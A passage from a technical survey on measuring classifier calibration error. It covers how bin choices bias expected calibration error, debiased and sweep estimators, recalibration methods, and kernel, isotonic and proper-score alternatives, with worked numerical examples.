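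Roelofs and colleagues also found that the estimate can be too high or too low, and that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. The number of bins has to grow more slowly than the sample, because the noise floor depends on M/n, the ratio of bins to cases. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* used one bin for every 20 cases in experiments on sentiment classifiers and got persistently inflated estimates. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives a number of bins that minimises its bound on the bias.

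In 2019, Kumar and colleagues tested how the number of bins affects the measured calibration error of a real network, a VGG16 image classifier with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet. Of the 50,000 validation images, they used 20,000 to recalibrate the network, 5,000 to set the boundaries of equal-mass bins, and 25,000 to measure the L2 error. The measured error rose significantly with the number of bins. With 15 bins it was about 0.02, and they concluded that the true error was at least twice that. The L1 version and equal-width bins gave the same pattern on ImageNet, but the L1 results on CIFAR-10 were inconclusive because the error bars were too wide.

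Kumar and colleagues attribute the rise to miscalibration that coarser bins had hidden. Cancellation within the coarser bins could explain it, but the noise floor also rises with the number of bins. For uniform scores and 25,000 cases, the L2 floor is about 0.010 with 15 bins and 0.026 with 100. If a model's binned error were 0.017 in both cases, the estimate without noise subtraction would be about 0.020 with 15 bins and 0.031 with 100. Bootstrap intervals, which Kumar and colleagues used to judge significance, show how much an estimate varies but don't remove this bias. The experiment shows that the result depends heavily on the bins, but it is weaker evidence that the true error was at least 0.04.

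### How the settings change which method looks best

Comparisons between models would still be valid if binning shifted every model's ECE by the same amount. Nixon and colleagues tested this by applying eight recalibration methods to a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and ranking the results under 32 versions of the calibration error. The versions came from five choices: equal-width or equal-mass bins, the highest score or all class scores, classes pooled or separate, very small scores kept or dropped, and the L1 or L2 norm. Some of their rankings are below. The standard settings are equal-width bins, the highest score, pooled classes and L1.

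| Change to the standard settings | Best method | Rank of temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| None | Temperature scaling | 1 |
| L2 norm | Temperature scaling | 1 |
| Equal-mass bins | Bootstrap histogram binning | 5 |
| All class scores | Temperature scaling tuned to minimise ECE | 2 |
| Separate classes | Class-by-class histogram binning | 3 |
| Separate classes and L2 norm | Neural network scaling | 3 |

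Changing only the type of bin moved temperature scaling from first place to fifth. With separate classes, changing only the norm moved class-by-class histogram binning from first place to last. Rankings also changed with the number of bins. Between 10 and 50 bins, the average rank correlation (1 means identical rankings) was 0.59 for versions with equal-mass bins and 0.37 for those with equal-width bins.

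Noise doesn't explain all of these disagreements. Measuring classes separately tests a stricter kind of calibration, and a method can be good at one kind and bad at another. But ranks don't show how close the methods were. In another CIFAR-10 comparison from the same paper, the ECE was 0.0070 for ordinary histogram binning and 0.0132 for the class-by-class version. Those figures are close to the floor of 0.012 for 10,000 uniform scores, although CIFAR-10 scores are far from uniform and their floor is probably lower.

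Estimating calibration error separately for each class also increases the noise, because dividing a test set among K classes has about the same effect as using K times as many bins. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images for each of its 1,000 classes. With 15 bins per class and uniform scores, a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured error of roughly 0.17. Nixon and colleagues report class-by-class errors between 0.156 and 0.224 on ImageNet, so noise could account for much of the error they report.

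The choice of bins can mislead someone choosing a recalibration method. Roelofs and colleagues estimated the true calibration errors of ten image classifiers by fitting smooth curves to their outputs, and then chose between histogram binning, temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function. Choosing by binned ECE led to the same method as choosing by the fitted curves for only three of the ten classifiers. The fitted curves are estimates too, but they don't have the noise floor of the binned ECE.

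More recent work has found both reversals and stable rankings. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-100 and measured their accuracy and binned ECE after temperature scaling, at many points during training. The relation between the two reversed when they changed the number of bins from 5 to 2,000. Their test set had 5,000 images, so 2,000 bins left two or three images in each. With so few images per bin, the ECE is mostly noise, and the noise is larger for a model with less certain scores, whether or not it is calibrated.

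Rankings are steadier across commonly used settings. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the order of individual models depended on the version of ECE, but the same families tended to offer the best combinations of accuracy and calibration. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), the ECE of a model's original scores ranged from 0.133 to 0.156 under five binning rules. Temperature scaling ranked first under all five, followed by isotonic regression and then the original scores. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) likewise reports that the ranking of methods stayed the same from 20 to 50 bins. Segmentation models label every pixel of an image, so each bin holds far more scores than in ordinary classification.

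The choice of bins can greatly change the size of the difference between two ECEs without changing which is lower. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked language models to answer questions and state their confidence as a number. When GPT-5.2 stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, its ECE was 0.082 with 10 equal-width bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. A scale from 0 to 20 gave a lower ECE at every bin count. The difference was 0.028 with 10 equal-width bins, but only 0.003 with 10 equal-mass bins (0.048 for the shorter scale against 0.051).

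Stated confidences are a problem for equal-mass bins because so many are identical. GPT-5.2 used only 21 different numbers on the scale from 0 to 100, and the three most common made up 85% of its replies. Ten equal-mass bins must therefore split identical scores between bins, which adds noise but no information about η. Giving each number its own bin would avoid both the splitting and the cancellation, though the rarely used numbers would still have few cases.

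## Can the binned estimate be corrected?

The binned ECE can be partly corrected. Sampling noise inflates it, and gaps of opposite sign cancel inside a bin. The noise is easier to correct because the variation in an average of 0s and 1s follows a known formula, so a tester can estimate the inflation and subtract it. Better-chosen bins reduce the cancellation, but eliminating it requires changing the model so that all cases in a bin get the same score.

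### Subtracting the noise

Take a bin with 50 cases, all with a score of 0.80, and an observed frequency of 0.70. The squared gap is 0.0100, and some of that is chance. If the true frequency is η, the squared gap averages

E[(ȳ − s)²] = (η − s)² + η(1 − η)/n_b.

The last term is the variance of the observed frequency ȳ. It depends on the unknown η, but we can estimate it from the data with ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(n_b − 1), which has the same average. Here the estimate is 0.7 × 0.3 / 49 = 0.0043, so the corrected squared gap is 0.0100 − 0.0043 = 0.0057. Taking the square root gives a gap of about 0.076 instead of 0.10.

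The debiased estimate applies this correction in every bin:

Σ_b (n_b / n) · [(ȳ_b − s̄_b)² − ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b)/(n_b − 1)].

For the 200 cases in the last section's worked example, the numbers are:

| Bin | Cases | Squared gap | Estimated noise | Difference | Share × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 20 | 0.0025 | 0.0067 | −0.0042 | −0.00042 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 30 | 0.0100 | 0.0083 | 0.0017 | 0.00026 |
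| 0.4–0.6 | 40 | 0 | 0.0064 | −0.0064 | −0.00128 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 50 | 0.0144 | 0.0049 | 0.0095 | 0.00238 |
| 0.8–1 | 60 | 0.0064 | 0.0022 | 0.0042 | 0.00127 |

The last column adds up to 0.0022. Without the correction the total is 0.0073, so noise accounts for about 70% of the uncorrected total. With the correction, the L2 error falls from 0.085 to 0.047.

Two of the rows are negative, as an unbiased estimate of a squared error must sometimes be. Replacing the negative entries with zeros would keep the upward errors and discard the downward ones, raising the total in this example from 0.0022 to 0.0039. The total can also be negative, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) replaces a negative total with zero, which brings back only a little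 of the bias.

The formula assumes that all cases in a bin have the same score. When they don't, Sun and colleagues take the difference y − s for each case, multiply the differences for every pair of distinct cases in the bin, and average the products. Chance errors in two independent cases are unrelated, so each product equals, on average, the square of the bin's true gap. The ordinary squared gap is biased upward only because it also includes each case's difference multiplied by itself. When the scores are identical, the pair method gives the same answer as the formula above.

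Either version needs at least two cases in a bin. *h-calibration* (2025), a paper on recalibration, reports a debiased error only for equal-mass bins because equal-width bins may contain too few cases for a stable calculation.

### Why the absolute error is harder

Squaring makes the correction simple because the average noise term is the same whatever the true gap is. With absolute values, the right amount to subtract depends on the true gap, which is unknown. Suppose the bin of 50 cases has a true frequency of 0.70. The observed frequency then has a standard deviation of about 0.065. Noise raises the average absolute gap from 0 to about 0.052 if the score is also 0.70, but only from 0.10 to about 0.103 if the score is 0.80.

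Kumar and colleagues propose a workaround for the L1 error. They treat the observed frequencies as the true ones, simulate new frequencies by adding normal noise, and measure how much the binned ECE rises on average. They then subtract that rise from the original estimate. This gave more accurate estimates in their tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but they call it a heuristic and prove no guarantee for it.

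The method undercorrects when the model is well calibrated. In a perfectly calibrated bin, the observed gap is entirely noise, and the simulation adds independent noise of equal size. Together they are √2 times as large as either one, so the average rise is √2 − 1, or 41%, of the bias. The other 59% stays in the estimate. The squared version is better for debiasing the estimate when the model is well calibrated.

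### How much data the correction saves

The correction comes from meteorology, where "reliability" means the calibration term of the Brier score. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (Bröcker, 2012) showed that the usual decomposition of the score overestimates how well a forecaster could do after recalibration. *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* (Ferro and Fricker, 2012) showed that the decomposition also overestimates the calibration term. Ferro and Fricker proved that no decomposition is completely unbiased and proposed one with smaller biases, which they tried on seasonal forecasts of sea-surface temperature.

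Kumar and colleagues calculated how much data the correction saves. Suppose a model gives B different scores, none of them too rare, and has an L2 calibration error of E. Ignoring logarithmic factors, estimating E² to within 50% with high probability takes a number of cases proportional to B/E² with the uncorrected estimate and √B/E² with the debiased one.

The square root appears because the errors that remain after the correction have different signs. Without the correction, every bin adds a positive error of roughly 1/n, for a total of about B/n. With it, some bins are too high and others too low. These independent errors mostly cancel, so their sum grows only like √B/n.

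The table shows the difference for a perfectly calibrated model with uniform scores and 1,000 test cases, using large-sample approximations. All figures are squared errors. For comparison, a model that is off by 0.05 at every score has a squared error of 0.0025.

| Bins | Average uncorrected estimate | Standard deviation of debiased estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0025 | 0.0010 |
| 50 | 0.0083 | 0.0018 |
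| 100 | 0.0167 | 0.0026 |

The debiased estimate averages zero in every row. Extra bins still make it less precise, but the effect is much smaller than on the uncorrected estimate. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) finds the same square-root relationship for tests of calibration. When the binned error is small, the signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to n/√N, where n is the number of cases and N is the number of bins. Four times as many bins therefore require twice as many cases to keep the same ratio.

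Kumar and colleagues also tried the estimator on a VGG16 network that they had recalibrated on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images. They treated the other 7,000 images as the whole population, so that they knew the true calibration error, and drew samples from them 1,000 times. With 100 bins per class, the debiased estimates were much closer to the true value. With 10 bins the results were mixed, although the debiased estimator avoided the worst errors.

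These corrections apply to the binned error, which is never larger than the true calibration error. Subtracting the noise does not remove the effect of cancellation within bins. It can also move the estimate further from the true calibration error, because the noise in an uncorrected estimate partly offsets that cancellation.

### Letting the data choose the number of bins

To compare estimators, one needs models whose true calibration error is known. Roelofs and colleagues built them from the outputs of ten real image classifiers:

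1. They fitted a smooth distribution to each classifier's highest scores and a smooth curve to its calibration function.
2. They computed the true error implied by the two fitted curves.
3. They drew 1,000 artificial test sets from the curves and applied each estimator to them.
4. They took the average estimate minus the true error as the estimator's bias.

Equal-mass bins also outperformed equal-width bins with the debiased estimator, but by less on ImageNet, where the scores are less crowded near 1.

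They also proposed an estimator, ECE-sweep, which chooses the number of bins by checking whether the observed frequencies rise with the score. It sorts the cases by score and divides them into two equal-mass bins, then three, then four, and so on. It stops as soon as a bin has a lower observed frequency than the bin before it, goes back to the last number of bins without such a drop, and computes the ordinary binned error with those bins.

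For example, suppose twelve cases, sorted by score, have the labels 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Two bins have frequencies of 1/6 and 5/6, and three bins have 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. With four bins, the frequency drops from 1/3 in the first bin to 0 in the second, so ECE-sweep uses three bins.

The method assumes that the calibration function is monotonic, so it treats any drop as a sign that the bins are too small and noise dominates the estimate. Roelofs and colleagues argue that maximum likelihood training produces a monotonic calibration function when data are unlimited.

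Averaged over datasets, networks and sample sizes, the absolute bias was 0.35 percentage points for ECE-sweep and 0.50 for the debiased estimator, both with equal-mass bins. ECE-sweep also selected the same recalibration method as the fitted curves for seven of the ten classifiers, compared with three for the standard ECE. For perfectly calibrated models, however, the debiased estimator had the smaller bias. In a simulation of a calibrated model with uniform scores, four or fewer bins were best, and ECE-sweep used too many. ECE-sweep also can't return a negative value, so its estimates can't average to the true error of zero.

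The comparison favours ECE-sweep because every curve that Roelofs and colleagues fitted is monotone, as ECE-sweep assumes. If a real network's calibration function decreases somewhere, ECE-sweep may treat the drop as noise and stop at bins wide enough to hide it. The fitted curves were also only approximate. The binned error of the simulated data differed from that of the real data by 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points, more than the biases being compared. The ranking of the estimators could still be right, but a difference of 0.15 points in simulation is weak evidence about which to use on a particular network.

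### How many bins theory recommends

Futami and Fujisawa approached the choice of bins through proofs. They assume a yes-or-no outcome and a calibration function whose slope is at most L. For B equal-width bins and n test cases, they prove that the average distance between the binned ECE and the true L1 error is at most

(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2 / n).

The first term covers the error from averaging within bins, and it shrinks as bins are added. The second covers sampling noise and grows with the number of bins. The sum is smallest when B is proportional to the cube root of n, and the bound then shrinks like 1/n^(1/3). With equal-mass bins, the bound has the same rates but larger constants. *PAC-Bayes Analysis for Recalibration in Classification* (2024) derives the same cube-root rule for more than two classes.

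With L = 1, the slope of a perfectly calibrated model, the formula gives:

| Test cases n | Bins that minimise the bound | Value of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 49 | 0.12 |
| 100,000 | 105 | 0.057 |
| 1,000,000 | 226 | 0.027 |

Published calibration errors are often a few percentage points, so even with 100,000 cases the bound is too loose to serve as an error bar. It is loose because it has to cover the worst calibration function that the assumption allows. For a perfectly calibrated model, binning hides no miscalibration, yet the first term is still 2/B. The useful result is the cube-root rate, but its constant depends on L, which nobody knows for a real network. In their experiments, Futami and Fujisawa used n^(1/3) bins, rounded down, which gives 21 bins for 10,000 cases where the table gives 49.

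They also conclude that binning can't take advantage of a very smooth calibration function. Their bound for binning stays at 1/n^(1/3) as the function gets smoother, whereas other methods can in principle converge faster.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* tested the cube-root rule on the squared error without noise subtraction and found that the rule's accuracy varied. In simulations, the rule needed more cases to give accurate estimates when the calibration function oscillated more. On Amazon reviews, its estimates were noticeably biased for two of four sentiment classifiers, compared with a debiased estimate from 50,000 reviews.

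Debiasing increases the best number of bins, because less noise allows finer bins. Sun and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for their debiased squared estimate, in which the number of bins should grow like n^(2/5) for top-label calibration and a calibration function of limited slope. Leaving constants aside, that gives about 40 bins for 10,000 cases, compared with about 22 from the cube root.

### Changing the model so that its error can be measured

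If a model gives only B different scores, each score can have its own bin, so errors at different scores don't cancel. The binned error then equals the model's true calibration error, and the debiased formula estimates it without assuming smoothness.

Histogram binning, which replaces each score with the frequency observed in its bin, produces such a model. Each of its B outputs is an average over only about n/B labels, so reaching an L2 error of ε takes a number of labelled cases proportional to B/ε². For 100 bins, a target error of 0.02 and true frequencies spread evenly from 0 to 1, that is about 42,000 cases. The tester must then measure the error on new data, because every gap is zero by construction on the data that set the outputs.

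Kumar and colleagues designed the scaling-binning calibrator to need fewer labels. It splits the recalibration data into three parts:

1. On the first part, fit a simple function from scores to probabilities, such as a sigmoid curve.
2. On the second part, choose bins that each contain the same number of fitted values.
3. On the third part, average the fitted values in each bin, and use that average as the model's output for the bin.

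The method needs fewer cases because it averages fitted values instead of labels. In a bin with 50 cases whose fitted values lie between 0.78 and 0.82, the average of the labels has a standard error of about 0.057, while the average of the fitted values has a standard error of about 0.002. Only the first step uses labels. Up to logarithmic factors, the method needs a number of cases proportional to B + 1/ε², so the number of bins is added to the 1/ε² term instead of multiplying it.

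With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for recalibration and 100 bins per class, scaling-binning had a 35% lower class-by-class calibration error than histogram binning. On ImageNet, its top-label calibration error was one-fifth that of histogram binning.

The saving depends on the fitted function. The squared error is guaranteed to be at most twice that of the best function in the chosen family, plus ε². If no sigmoid describes the model's miscalibration well, a substantial error can remain however much data there is. The binning step at least lets the tester measure that error, which isn't possible with the sigmoid alone. Histogram binning isn't limited by the choice of function, because it doesn't assume any particular shape.

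Both methods make the scores coarser. If one bin covers 0.90 to 1, cases at 0.91 and 0.99 get the same score, so a user can't choose to act only above 0.95. When scores are uniform and calibrated, ten equal bins raise the Brier score only slightly, from 0.1667 to 0.1675, but the increase can be much larger for real networks. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, Kumar and colleagues looked for the model with the best Brier score whose L2 error was confidently below 0.015. They could use 100 bins with the debiased estimator but only 15 with the uncorrected one, and the 15-bin model had a 13% higher Brier score. A likely reason is that most class scores are close to 0 or 1, so a few equal-mass bins have to cover everything in between.

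Recalibration also uses labelled cases that could have been used for training or testing. Futami and Fujisawa reused the training set for histogram binning instead of 100 separate cases. This lowered the measured bias in three of four comparisons, for example from 0.0085 to 0.0058 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the fourth, on CIFAR-10, the bias rose from 0.0139 to 0.0197. Their theory justifies reuse only when the model hasn't overfitted its training data much.

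### Oscillations finer than the bins

The earlier sine wave, with amplitude 0.1 and period 0.01, has a true L1 error of about 0.064 when the scores are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. With 20 equal bins, the wave averages to zero within each bin, so debiasing gives an accurate estimate of the binned error, which is zero, rather than the true error.

With 120 bins, each bin covers half a period of the wave, so the wave becomes visible. The binned squared error is 0.0041. On 5,000 cases, the debiased estimate would average that value, with a standard deviation of about 0.001. The uncorrected estimate would average about 0.009, more than half of it noise. So debiasing helps to find fine oscillations if the tester uses enough bins. ECE-sweep would stop before reaching 120 bins, because with about 40 cases per bin, chance alone makes some frequencies drop from one bin to the next.

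A wave ten times as fast would also cancel out within each of the 120 bins. Finding it would take about 1,200 bins with only four cases in each, which would make the debiased estimate too noisy to reliably distinguish the wave from zero. For any number of bins, some wave is fast enough to cancel out within each bin.

Histogram binning with 20 bins would produce a model that is close to calibrated, and a tester could confirm this. The wave would remain in the data as a difference between cases that now share a score. The original model would still be off by 0.064 on average, so the binned model's low error is a reason to deploy the binned model but not the original.

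## Can a fitted calibration curve replace the bins?

Any method for recalibrating a model can also measure its calibration error. The tester fits the recalibration function to the test set, treats it as η, and averages its distance from the scores. Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022) prove in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View* that the binned ECE is an estimate of this kind.

The curve behind the binned ECE is a row of disconnected line segments, one per bin, each with slope 1. Least squares sets only the height of each segment, and the best height gives

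η̂(s) = s + (ȳ_b − s̄_b)

for every score s in bin b. In the earlier example with 200 cases, the bin from 0.6 to 0.8 had a mean score of 0.72 and a frequency of 0.60, so the curve there is s − 0.12. Every score in the bin is 0.12 away from the curve, which is the gap that enters the ECE.

Using flat steps instead would give a different number, although reliability diagrams drawn as bars suggest them and Berta and colleagues describe the curve that way. Suppose a calibrated model's scores are spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8, and the outcome happens in 70% of those cases. The scores are on average 0.05 away from a flat step at 0.7, but they lie exactly on the sloping line.

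Few people would draw η as this curve, which jumps at every bin boundary and has slope 1 in between. Kängsepp and colleagues propose connected line segments with free slopes. They choose the number of segments by cross-validation, which splits the cases into groups called folds, fits the curve on all folds but one, checks the fit on the remaining fold, and repeats this for each fold. Any such choice is a trade-off between a flexible curve, which follows the noise in the labels, and a rigid one, which can miss the true shape of η.

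They compared the options on CIFAR-5m, a set of 5 million synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. It is large enough to estimate η very precisely from a million extra images. Each estimator got between 1,000 and 10,000 images, and the networks had already been recalibrated. The connected segments gave the most accurate curve, on average 0.0063 away from η, compared with 0.0095 for 15 equal-mass bins. But they did not give the most accurate estimate of the calibration error. The debiased bins were among the best methods for that, because a curve that is too far from the diagonal in some places and too close in others can still have the right average distance. Isotonic regression was best at ranking six recalibration methods, with a rank correlation of 0.66 for top-label calibration.

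### Kernel regression

Kernel regression estimates η(s) as a weighted average of the labels, with more weight on cases whose scores are close to s:

η̂(s) = Σ_i k(s, s_i) y_i / Σ_i k(s, s_i).

*A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator* (Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko, 2022) takes the weights k from a beta distribution that peaks at s_i. Unlike a normal curve, this distribution puts no weight outside the interval from 0 to 1. The estimator leaves each case out of the sums when computing η̂ at that case's own score. With more than two classes, a Dirichlet distribution over the whole score vector replaces the beta distribution, so the method extends to full-vector calibration without dividing the space of vectors into bins.

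A number h, the bandwidth, sets how far the weights spread. With h = 0.01, the standard deviation of the weights is about 0.05 around a score of 0.5 and about 0.02 around a score of 0.95. A badly chosen bandwidth can ruin the estimate in either direction. Take a perfectly calibrated model with uniform scores:

- If h is close to 0, η̂(s) is the label of the nearest other case. The average distance |η̂(s) − s| is then about 1/3.
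- If h is very large, every case counts equally and η̂(s) is the base rate of 0.5 at every score. The average distance is then 0.25.

Too much smoothing therefore inflates the estimated calibration error, whereas bins that are too wide hide some of the real error. Popordanoska and colleagues pick the bandwidth that best predicts where the left-out scores fall. This criterion doesn't use the labels, so it can select a bandwidth that closely fits a cluster of scores near 1 but is too narrow to average out the noise in their labels.

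In simulations with four and eight classes, the kernel estimate approached the true full-vector error as the sample grew, while binned estimates were still poor at 20,000 cases. Popordanoska and colleagues prove that the kernel estimate is consistent if the density of the scores is smooth enough and the bandwidth shrinks to zero. They also give a convergence rate of n^(−1/2), but they derive it for a fixed bandwidth, with which the estimate converges to the error of a smoothed curve. That rate can't hold for the true error across all calibration functions of limited slope, because the detection limit that Lee and colleagues proved for those functions falls only like n^(−2/5) with two classes, and much more slowly with more classes.

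On real networks, temperature scaling often raised the kernel estimate of the full-vector error, for example from 0.133 to 0.170 for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. The increase may be real, since a single temperature can't correct a whole vector. But temperature scaling also spreads out scores crowded near 1, which leaves each score with fewer close neighbours and makes the kernel curve noisier.

### Isotonic regression

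Isotonic regression needs no bandwidth. It finds the non-decreasing function with the lowest squared error on the labels, using a procedure called pool adjacent violators:

1. Sort the cases by score and treat each one as its own block.
2. If a block has a lower average label than the block before it, merge the two and average their labels.
3. Repeat until the averages never decrease.

For the twelve labels from the ECE-sweep example (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1), the procedure ends with four blocks of 1, 5, 4 and 2 cases, whose average labels are 0, 0.2, 0.75 and 1. The blocks are bins whose number and boundaries come from the data. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) points out that the fitted values always have zero calibration error on the data used to fit them, because each value is the average label in its block.

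*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) bases a reliability diagram and an error measure on the isotonic regression curve, an approach it calls CORP. In one example, with 86 rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger, the binned diagrams for one forecasting method look drastically different with 9, 10 and 11 bins, while isotonic regression gives only one diagram. The error of the curve shrinks like n^(−1/2) if the model has a small number of different scores, and like n^(−1/3) if the scores are continuous.

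CORP compares three average losses on the same cases: the loss of the original scores, the loss of the isotonic values, and the loss of a constant forecast at the base rate. Suppose the twelve cases have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. Their Brier score is 0.192. The isotonic values have a Brier score of 0.129, and the constant 0.5 has 0.250. The decomposition is

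0.192 = (0.192 − 0.129) − (0.250 − 0.129) + 0.250.

The first bracket, 0.063, is the miscalibration term, which is the loss that recalibration removes. The second, 0.121, measures how well the scores separate cases, and the last term is the uncertainty of the base rate. The same formula works for log loss or any other proper score.

The identity function is non-decreasing, so the isotonic fit can never have a higher Brier score than the original scores. The miscalibration term is therefore never negative, and it is positive on average even for a perfectly calibrated model. With only twelve cases, chance could easily account for all of the 0.063. The method also assumes that η never decreases. If η dips, isotonic regression flattens the dip, however much data there is.

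### Why a plug-in estimate runs high

A plug-in estimate averages |η̂(s) − s|, the distance between the fitted curve and the score, so it counts any noise in the curve as miscalibration. The variance of η̂(s) adds to the expected squared distance, just as the variance of the observed frequency does in a bin.

The added error depends on how many numbers the fit can adjust. For a least-squares curve with p adjustable numbers, the variance averages about p/n times the noise variance of a single label. For a calibrated model with uniform scores, this is p/(6n), the same as the noise term for p bins. With 1,000 cases, 15 bins give an average squared error of 0.0025, and a smooth curve with three adjustable numbers gives about 0.0005. This is the main advantage of a simple curve, but it disappears if the true shape needs more than three numbers.

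Fitting the curve on separate cases doesn't remove the upward bias. The plug-in formula doesn't use the labels again after the fit, so noise in the curve inflates the estimate just as much when the curve comes from other data. The kernel estimate leaves out each case's own label and still tends to be too high. Changing what the tester computes from the curve works better.

### Calibration error as removable loss

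The alternative is to measure how much recalibration would lower a proper score. Let ℓ(s, y) be a proper loss, and let L(s, q) = qℓ(s, 1) + (1 − q)ℓ(s, 0) be the expected loss of reporting s when the true probability is q. Because the loss is proper, L(s, q) is lowest at s = q. The extra cost of reporting s,

d(s, q) = L(s, q) − L(q, q),

is therefore never negative. Among cases with score S, the true probability is η(S), so their expected loss is L(S, η(S)). Averaging over the scores gives

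E[ℓ(S, Y)] = E[d(S, η(S))] + E[L(η(S), η(S))].

The first term is a calibration error, and the second is the refinement term. For the Brier score, d(s, q) = (s − q)² and L(q, q) = q(1 − q), which gives the split in the first section. For log loss, d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It penalises a score of 0.001 for an event with probability 0.05 far more heavily than the squared error does.

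*Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (Gruber and Buettner, 2022) calls any error of the form E[d(S, η(S))] a proper calibration error. If the loss is strictly proper, the error is zero only for a calibrated model. *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues, 2024) estimates all of these errors by substituting the kernel curve for η in d. It also shows that one can instead estimate the refinement term and subtract it from the average loss. Both methods require η, so neither is easier.

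Now pass the scores through a function g before computing the loss. The refinement term doesn't change, because it depends only on η(S):

E[ℓ(g(S), Y)] = E[d(g(S), η(S))] + E[L(η(S), η(S))].

Subtracting this from the previous equation gives

E[ℓ(S, Y)] − E[ℓ(g(S), Y)] = E[d(S, η(S))] − E[d(g(S), η(S))].

The right-hand side is the calibration error minus a quantity that is never negative and equals zero when g = η. The calibration error is therefore the largest reduction in expected loss that any recalibration function can achieve. For the model with scores 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 in the first section, the largest possible reduction in the Brier score is 0.232 − 0.219 = 0.013, which is the squared calibration error.

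Gruber and Buettner use the split to get an upper bound on the squared calibration error. The refinement term of the Brier score is never negative, so the squared calibration error is at most the Brier score. The Brier score is easy to estimate without bias, but the bound can be very loose. In this example, the Brier score is 0.232 and the squared calibration error is 0.013. The bound becomes tight only when the model is nearly always right.

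The same reasoning is more useful for measuring an improvement. Suppose a recalibration method changes the three scores to 0.25, 0.6 and 0.8. Cases that shared a score still do, and no groups have merged, so the refinement term doesn't change. The Brier score therefore falls by exactly as much as the squared calibration error, 0.00975. A tester can estimate this fall without knowing η, but can't work out from it the 0.00325 that remains. Gruber and Buettner found that common estimates of such improvements varied widely with the size of the test set. On small test sets, some would even have led a tester to think that recalibration had made the model worse.

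The result requires a one-to-one recalibration function. Temperature scaling is one-to-one, but histogram binning can map different scores to the same value and lose refinement. With more than two classes, the result also applies only to the full score vector, because two images with the same highest score can have different highest scores after temperature scaling. This can change the refinement term for top-label calibration.

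### Why held-out folds give a lower bound

No tester knows the best g, but any g gives a lower bound on the calibration error, because the equation above subtracts a quantity that is never negative. In practice, a tester can estimate the bound by cross-validation:

1. Split the test set into folds, for example five.
2. Fit a recalibration function ĝ on four of them.
3. On the fifth, compute the average loss of the original scores minus the average loss of the recalibrated scores.
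4. Repeat for each fold and average the results.

The tester fits ĝ without using the labels in the fifth fold. For any ĝ fitted on the other folds, the average in step 3 is therefore an unbiased estimate of the loss that ĝ removes, which is at most the calibration error. A noisy or badly shaped curve lowers the estimate. If the tester fits and evaluates ĝ on the same cases, as CORP does, ĝ also fits chance variation in the labels. This inflates the estimate, so the lower bound no longer holds.

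The bound needs no assumption about η, and the impossibility results don't contradict it. In world B, where η jumps between 0 and 1 billions of times, the fitted curve would stay close to the diagonal and the estimate would be close to zero. The true error is 1/3, so the bound is valid but far too low to be useful.

The bound also holds only on average. A single estimate can exceed the true error by chance, and this is more likely if a tester tries many kinds of curve and reports the largest result.

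### The L1 error needs only a sign

The absolute gap |s − q| is not the extra cost d(s, q) of any fixed proper loss. Where a loss is smooth, a small mistake in the score costs an amount proportional to its square, and Berta and colleagues prove that no fixed proper loss has a cost proportional to the mistake at every score. Their solution is to let the loss depend on the model's original score s. If z is the recalibrated score, the loss is

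ℓ_s(z, y) = sign(z − s) · (s − y),

where the sign is +1, −1 or, when z = s, 0. The original scores then have a loss of exactly zero, and the estimate of the calibration error becomes the average of

sign(ĝ(s) − s) · (y − s)

over the held-out cases. The fitted curve only decides whether each difference y − s counts with a plus or a minus. Among cases with score s, the difference averages η(s) − s. If the curve is on the same side of s as η, the average is therefore |η(s) − s|, exactly the gap that the L1 error needs. If the curve is on the wrong side, the average is −|η(s) − s|, so the estimate loses twice the gap at that score. How far the curve is from s makes no difference.

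Suppose a model gives half of all cases a score of 0.6 and the other half 0.9, and the true frequencies are 0.65 and 0.75. The true L1 error is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.10, and the true squared error is 0.0125. Suppose the fitted curve has values of 0.75 and 0.80 at these scores, so it misses the true frequencies by 0.10 and 0.05. The curve is above 0.6 and below 0.9, as the true frequencies are, so the L1 estimate averages exactly 0.10. The plug-in estimate would be 0.125. The Brier score version averages 0.0125 − 0.00625 = 0.00625, half the true squared error, because it subtracts the curve's own squared error.

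A held-out fold with 50 cases at each score might have 33 cases with label 1 at 0.6 and 37 at 0.9. The differences, label minus score, add up to 33 − 30 = 3 at 0.6 and 37 − 45 = −8 at 0.9. The curve reverses the sign of the second sum, so the estimate is (3 + 8)/100 = 0.11.

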